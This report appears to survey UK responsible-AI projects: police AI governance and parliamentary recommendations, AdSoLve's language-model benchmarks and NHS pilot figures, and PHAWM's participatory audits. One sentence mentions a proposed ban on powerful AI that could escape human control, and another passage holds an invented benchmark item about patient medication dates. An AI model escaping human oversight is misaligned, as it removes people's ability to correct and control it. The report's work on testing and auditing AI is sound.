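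Before the trials, the team asked specialists in policing, law, psychology, linguistics and the AI industry to criticise its scenarios. RAi UK says the organisers expected the hardest questions to be about algorithms, but the most common view was that "the AI is rarely the real problem". The invented face match above would support that view, since most of the damage came from what people did after the alert.

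The project's most practical product for police forces is the Responsible AI Checklist for Policing, which covers whether a tool is technically valid and whether it supports accurate and relevant decisions. According to PROBabLE Futures' *Recent news and publications*, the team developed the checklist with the police chiefs' AI group, and forces have received it along with case studies.

The best evidence of the checklist's use comes from outside the project. The Society of Evidence Based Policing's *Beyond Responsible AI* describes it as part of procurement guidance and "increasingly a condition of funding". AIPAS's own tool for the same forces seems less well established. But the checklist is not compulsory in law. A tool could also pass every technical test without saving time or helping to catch more offenders, and the society argues that policing still has no systematic way to learn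 whether AI tools solve the problems they were bought for.

### The case for more police AI

Ministers and police leaders think moving too slowly is the larger risk. In June 2026 the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre to develop, test and spread AI in policing. Walker-Smith (2026), in *PoliceAI*, reports the promise that officers will spend less time at desks and more time protecting their communities. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) puts the possible saving at the equivalent of 3,000 officers.

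Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* gives two examples from early trials. In a kidnapping case, software reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours, and the suspect pleaded guilty early. In another, police instantly translated data equivalent to half a million e-books, which led to the arrest of a serious organised crime gang.

These uses are well chosen because detectives can watch the clips the software finds and a human translator can check the crucial messages, so the AI's output need not serve as evidence by itself. The project's researchers would probably accept both uses, since they too see value in well-tested tools for well-defined jobs. But two successes don't show what the same tools miss or how they perform in ordinary cases. The figure of 3,000 officers is a forecast, and it would need to account for added work like the extra disclosure in Hertfordshire.

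Police leaders also object to waiting for new laws. Liberty, a campaign group that uses the project's map, agrees with a police commissioner that Parliament can't write a new framework for every new tool. It concludes that the UK needs one adaptable law and a regulator with real power over the police.

### Evidence to Parliament

The project made a similar case to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers who began an inquiry into AI in July 2025. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to the Call for Evidence* (Jorgensen, Paul and Oswald, 2025) used live facial recognition as its main example. The Home Office had just announced ten new camera vans for seven forces. Police relied heavily on a 2023 evaluation that, according to the researchers, had significant limitations and pointed to racial bias. Nobody had published a comparison with less intrusive methods or an analysis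 of costs and benefits. The post of Surveillance Camera Commissioner was vacant and had never carried powers of inspection or enforcement.

RAi UK's own evidence, *RAi UK Submission in response to the Call for Evidence* (Kiden, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2025), addressed human rights problems and possible changes to the law. Sarah Kiden appeared before the committee on 29 October 2025. Karen Yeung, who led the RAi UK accelerator on equality and EU standards, was the committee's special adviser for the inquiry.

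The committee published its findings on 14 September 2026, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations and 39 conclusions. Much of what PROBabLE Futures had asked for has a counterpart in them:

| PROBabLE Futures, September 2025 | Joint Committee, September 2026 |
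|---|---|
| A law on police AI, grounded in human rights | An AI Bill for all sectors |
| Independent oversight of high-stakes systems | One statutory regulator with power to punish |
| No use of systems without a human rights evaluation | Prior approval for high-risk systems, and bans on some uses |
| Legal duties on vendors to explain their software | Transparency and due diligence duties along the supply chain |
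| Continuous technical testing in real settings | Monitoring of harms and risks by the regulator |

The committee went further in places. For instance, it would ban software that infers emotions and very powerful AI that could escape human control. It left the exact list of bans to a public consultation, so the future of live facial recognition remains open. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights' announcement of the report, also agrees with the project that the mere presence of a human in the loop is not enough.

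It is unclear how much credit the project can take for this. Neither the announcement nor the report's summary names PROBabLE Futures. The committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions, and other witnesses also wanted new legislation. The evidence shows only that the project made specific proposals and the committee reached similar ones a year later.

In December 2025, the Home Office opened a consultation on a legal framework for facial recognition and similar technologies. Thirteen of the project's researchers responded in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (Oswald, McCartney and colleagues, 2026). A law resulting from the consultation could bind the police even without a general AI Bill.

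The government missed its 14 November 2026 deadline to respond to the committee. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, urges the prime minister to introduce an AI Bill and complains that the government had not responded. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed "with no commitments".

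## Language models in medicine and law, and audits by non-experts: AdSoLve and PHAWM

The risks that PROBabLE Futures found in police use of LLMs also arise in hospitals and courts, where staff may use them to summarise long records. AdSoLve, the keystone project led by Queen Mary University of London, develops ways to test and improve these models. PHAWM, led by the University of Glasgow, develops audits that patients, teachers, librarians and other non-experts can carry out on many kinds of AI.

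### Testing language models on time and context

Maria Liakata, who leads AdSoLve, argues that organisations are adopting LLMs without thinking about the consequences. When UKRI announced the award in 2024, she pointed out that UK judges could already use LLMs to summarise cases, and that medical question-answering services for the public were coming.

The first step of AdSoLve's two-step plan is a benchmark, a shared set of tasks and scoring rules that exposes the limits of LLMs in real settings. The team develops it in workshops with specialists and partner organisations. Standards bodies and policymakers could base rules on the results, and companies and charities could run the tests on their own systems.

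The second step is to build components that correct some of the weaknesses. Several of the components should help a model keep track of time and circumstances in long documents, in conversations and in records that mix text with other data. The team also wants to reduce bias, protect privacy and bring models closer to human preferences.

An invented test item shows why reasoning about time is difficult for a language model. The model reads three notes about a patient and has to say which drug the patient should be taking on 5 June. On 3 March a GP prescribes drug A for high blood pressure. On 10 May the GP stops drug A because it makes the patient dizzy, and prescribes drug B instead. On 2 June a hospital letter about a knee injury lists drug A among the patient's medicines, because somebody copied an old record.

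The correct answer is drug B, but a model that relies on the newest document will output drug A. A tester can then shuffle the notes without changing their dates. Shuffling doesn't affect the correct answer, so if the model's answer changes, it was relying on the order of the text.

AdSoLve's team includes specialists in cancer research, psychiatry and legal text, and the same weakness would cause different problems in each field. Software that helps to diagnose or monitor cancer has to detect slow changes across several reports. A mental health service needs to tell a crisis that has passed from one that is returning, though a single message may read the same in both cases. A lawyer needs the law as it stood when the events took place, even if Parliament has since amended it.

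The question about the two drugs is easy to score because it has one right answer. A patient's history can have more than one correct summary, a difficulty PROBabLE Futures also met with police interviews. Clinicians have to decide which omissions matter, and they may disagree, so it makes sense to write the tests with practitioners, even though this is slow.

RAi UK's 2025 annual report describes AdSoLve's benchmarks in general terms and does not specify tasks, models or scores. Its figures on AdSoLve come from an NHS pilot.

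### The NHS pilot figures

According to RAi UK's annual report, three NHS trusts piloted a toolkit from AdSoLve and achieved "a 15% reduction in identified demographic bias in diagnostic AI tools", while clinicians' confidence in the AI's output rose by 20%. The report gives no study design, sample or baseline for either figure, and names neither the trusts nor the tools. RAi UK also says the toolkit is being considered for national guidelines on buying AI for healthcare, so the figures could affect purchases.

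The 15% could mean several things. Suppose a tool misses a disease in 8% of white patients and 12% of Black patients, a gap of four percentage points. Cutting the gap by 15% would reduce it to 3.4 points. The tool could achieve this by missing fewer Black patients, or by missing 8.6% of white patients, without helping any patients. The 15% could also refer to the number of problems, such as a fall from 20 to 17. The word "identified" makes the figure harder to interpret, because the amount of bias people identify depends on how hard they look.

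It is also unclear how the toolkit reduced bias. A test can reveal bias, but to reduce it someone has to retrain the tool, change its alert threshold, or stop using it for some patients. AdSoLve also works on language models, while "diagnostic AI tools" could equally mean software that reads scans.

Greater confidence in a tool helps when it rises in cases where the tool is reliable, but it can also lead doctors to accept more wrong suggestions. Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions, of which 90 are right. A wary doctor accepts 70 of the right ones and two of the wrong ones, while a more confident doctor accepts 85 of the right ones and eight of the wrong ones. The second doctor accepts 15 more right suggestions and six more wrong ones, and the effect on patients depends on how much harm the wrong ones do.

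RAi UK says the results translate directly to "more equitable patient care", but neither figure measures care. A useful trial would record how often clinicians accepted wrong advice, and how often they rejected good advice, before and after they got the toolkit. Without such data, the two percentages are weak evidence that the toolkit helped clinicians or patients.

### How a participatory audit works

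PHAWM (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies) brings together 31 researchers from seven universities with 28 outside partners, including Microsoft, Nokia and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. In a participatory audit, the people who use an AI system or are affected by its decisions assess it themselves.

The project works in four fields. In health it studies two systems that make predictions about patients and children. In media content it studies search engines and hate speech detectors. In cultural heritage it studies AI that writes catalogue data and summaries for historical collections, and in collaborative content generation it studies Wikipedia articles that AI and human editors write together.

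PHAWM's main product is a workbench, software that guides people through an audit. According to RAi UK, the first version dates from October 2025 and its code is openly available. The public launch followed on 18 February 2026, when the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) described the workbench as the project's first public outcome.

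The best-documented example is SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission), which NHS Scotland uses to predict how likely a person is to need emergency admission to hospital within the next year. Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy*, describe three workshops on SPARRA in late 2024. They chose 12 people aged 20 to 74 from 96 applicants, giving priority to under-represented groups. The purpose of the workshops was to design the workbench, and participants tried out the main parts of an audit in the process.

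An audit begins when the organisation that wants it, which the project calls the instigator, describes the AI system in plain language. For SPARRA, that would include what the score predicts, which records it uses and who sees it. The workshop participants wanted much more, including privacy and sustainability policies and detailed information on data and performance. The researchers worry that so much material could overwhelm people.

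The instigator then invites participants, who should include users of the system and people affected by it. For SPARRA, these would be health professionals and patients.

Next, the participants identify how the system could affect people. In the workshops, they listed whom a SPARRA score would affect and whether each effect would be good or bad. Facilitators condensed the bad effects into seven harms, which participants rated for likelihood and impact. Most of the ratings were close together, but participants were clearly most concerned that inaccurate scores for patients with little access to resources could delay their diagnoses.

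Choosing a measure was much harder. Participants suggested comparing the average score of patients with little access to resources to the average for everyone else, using income or employment status to tell the groups apart. SPARRA would pass if the averages matched. The participants assumed that poorer patients leave less data in the system and so get less accurate scores.

That test is easy to understand, but it can give the wrong result. Suppose 20% of poorer patients and 10% of other patients will need emergency admission. SPARRA would pass if it gave both groups an average score of 10%, even though that is half the poorer patients' actual risk. It would fail if it gave them average scores of 20% and 10%, which are correct. A better test compares each group's average score with the share of its patients who later need emergency admission.

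Neither test would work on SPARRA's existing data, because the system does not record income or employment. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues conclude that developers may have to collect more data before an audit. Patients would then lose some privacy, since they would have to tell the health service more about themselves. The deprivation level of a patient's neighbourhood could serve as a substitute, but it would misclassify poor people who live in richer areas.

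Once the data exist, participants see how the system performs on their measures. Each participant sets criteria, grades the system and decides whether it has passed. The instigator collects the grades and concerns and can use them to draw up an action plan. For SPARRA, the plan might be to gather better data on some patients, or to warn GPs that those patients' scores are less reliable.

### "Event" instead of "harm"

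A larger account of the health work covers 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents. They assessed SPARRA and the School Attachment Monitor, a prototype that analyses the speech of children aged five to nine to help psychologists understand their bonds with their carers. RAi UK also reports work with 96 cultural heritage professionals in six workshops and two evaluation sessions. The number of applicants for the SPARRA workshops was also 96, so one figure might be a copying error, though 96 people over eight sessions is plausible.

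Both groups preferred the word "event" to "harm" because they wanted audits to cover good outcomes as well as bad ones. An event could be a GP adjusting a patient's treatment because of a high score and preventing a hospital stay. The researchers had initially concentrated on risks, so the participants changed the method.

O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson (2025), in *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, give a second reason, that "harm" is subjective. They define an event as something measurable that an AI application triggers and that may affect people or other entities. Auditors can then judge how likely the event is, how large it is, and whether it is good or bad. The last judgement is still subjective, but people can agree that an event happens before they argue about whether it is harmful.

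Participants also felt constrained by having to pass or fail a system. They asked for a third option for effects that fit neither grade, according to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026). The university's description of the workbench at its February launch mentions only pass and fail, so the third option may not have been added by then.

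The work has produced several papers. The SPARRA paper at CHI 2025, a leading conference on how people interact with computers, is a four-page workshop paper with initial findings. The fuller study of the 17 participants appeared at the main conference a year later. RAi UK also lists a paper on a method called PRISM at EMNLP 2025, a major conference on language processing, but does not give its findings.

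### What non-experts notice and what they miss

The health study supports part of PHAWM's central claim, that people without AI expertise can audit AI. In *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI*, Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues (2026) found that participants identified effects missing from existing lists of AI harms. Eva Fringi, one of the two first authors, said the systems' developers did not seem to have thought of some of these effects. Participants struggled to decide how to measure the effects, but did better with step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier measures.

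*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026), a study of search engines, gives more detail on both points. It describes three workshops held with 21 people in November and December 2025. Participants searched a copy of English Wikipedia for "famous doctor" using two ranking programs, one that matched keywords and one that used a neural network to judge meaning.

The researchers first scored both programs on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results appear near the top. The keyword program scored 0.09 and the neural one scored 1. But participants soon saw that the famous doctors the neural program returned were mostly men (one note read "All dead? All men?") and mostly European.

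This is a gap in the relevance score, but it does not show that specialists would have missed the problem. Specialists have audited search engines for gender and racial bias for years, and they have measures of fair ranking that the study did not apply to these results. Facilitators had also given the participants a hint before the task by showing them a Wikipedia search for "chemist" whose results lacked women and ethnic minorities, and encouraging them to think about bias.

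A later task offers better evidence of what non-experts can contribute. Participants tried filters and a button that evened out the results across categories such as country. After using the system for a few minutes, one of them compared this to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". Specialists have similarly concluded that if a search engine's first pass selects a skewed set of pages, reordering them afterwards is unlikely to remove the skew completely.

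For the final task, the researchers had tampered with one article so that it rose from 17th place into the top five for the search "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. Although participants were carrying out an audit, they initially accepted the results and became suspicious only after facilitators had prompted them several times to look more closely.

Rezk and colleagues think participants trusted the neural program too much because it had succeeded earlier. That is plausible, and reporting only that clinicians' confidence rose would hide this danger. But every workshop did the tasks in the same order, so the study cannot separate the effect of trust from the difficulty of spotting the tampering. The participants were also recruited from a university campus and had said they were interested in the subject, so other people might do better or worse.

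The team responds that audits by non-experts should complement technical audits, which is easier to defend than replacing them. A specialist can check a search engine for known kinds of tampering and test whether risk scores are accurate for each group. Patients can say which groups to check and how a late diagnosis would harm them.

PHAWM's participants asked for a ready-made list of harms to start from. *Queering the Audits* (2026), a study outside PHAWM of AI harms to queer communities, suggests that such lists work. People without audit experience identified concrete harms with the help of a structured list and guided questions, though they assessed hypothetical scenarios rather than systems in use. But a list also steers people towards harms that specialists already know, and the best reason for asking newcomers is that they may think of others. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues want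 to use both specialists' lists and participants' own ideas. One way would be to have participants write down their concerns before they see the list.

### Whether an audit changes the system

PHAWM's workbench gives participants less power than the project's leader, Simone Stumpf, suggests when she says it will put "auditing power back in the hands of people" who best understand the effects of AI. The instigator describes the system, chooses whom to invite and decides what to do with the results. The organisation can keep using a system even if participants fail it.

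In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed people who work on AI systems. While 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% had involved such people. Developers mostly brought in outsiders to try prototypes or test usability, by which time many of the main decisions had probably been made. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed auditors, who saw the value of involving affected people but often lacked the tools to do it. The auditors also warned of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people mainly for appearances.

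PHAWM supplies some of the missing tools, and its method allows people other than the developer to start an audit. A hospital or council can audit a product before deciding whether to buy it. O'Hara and colleagues also provide separate routes for auditors with full, partial or no access to a system's workings. A patients' group or a charity could use the no-access route to examine a system's outputs without the owner's help, although it could not have tested SPARRA for bias against poorer patients that way.

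The team is also developing training and support for certification, and RAi UK says PHAWM is studying whether certified audits could help organisations show that they comply with AI regulation. A certificate would give companies a reason to hold audits and to fix what they find. Di Campli San Vito has suggested that vetting by a diverse group of people could become a selling point for AI.

A certificate used as a selling point can also mislead buyers. A company could invite friendly participants to the audit, let them choose a weak measure such as equal average scores, and advertise that it passed. A useful certificate would need rules on who takes part, a specialist to check the measures, and a published response to every failed criterion.

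Neither RAi UK nor the University of Glasgow has reported a system that changed because of a PHAWM audit. To look for such changes, PHAWM could borrow a step from *WeAudit* (2025), a study of a different audit tool in which ten industry practitioners reviewed reports that 45 student auditors had helped to produce. PHAWM could ask SPARRA's developers to review audit reports in the same way, then check a year later what they had changed. Public Health Scotland and NHS National Services Scotland contributed to the project's health work, so PHAWM already has health service contacts who could help with such a trial.
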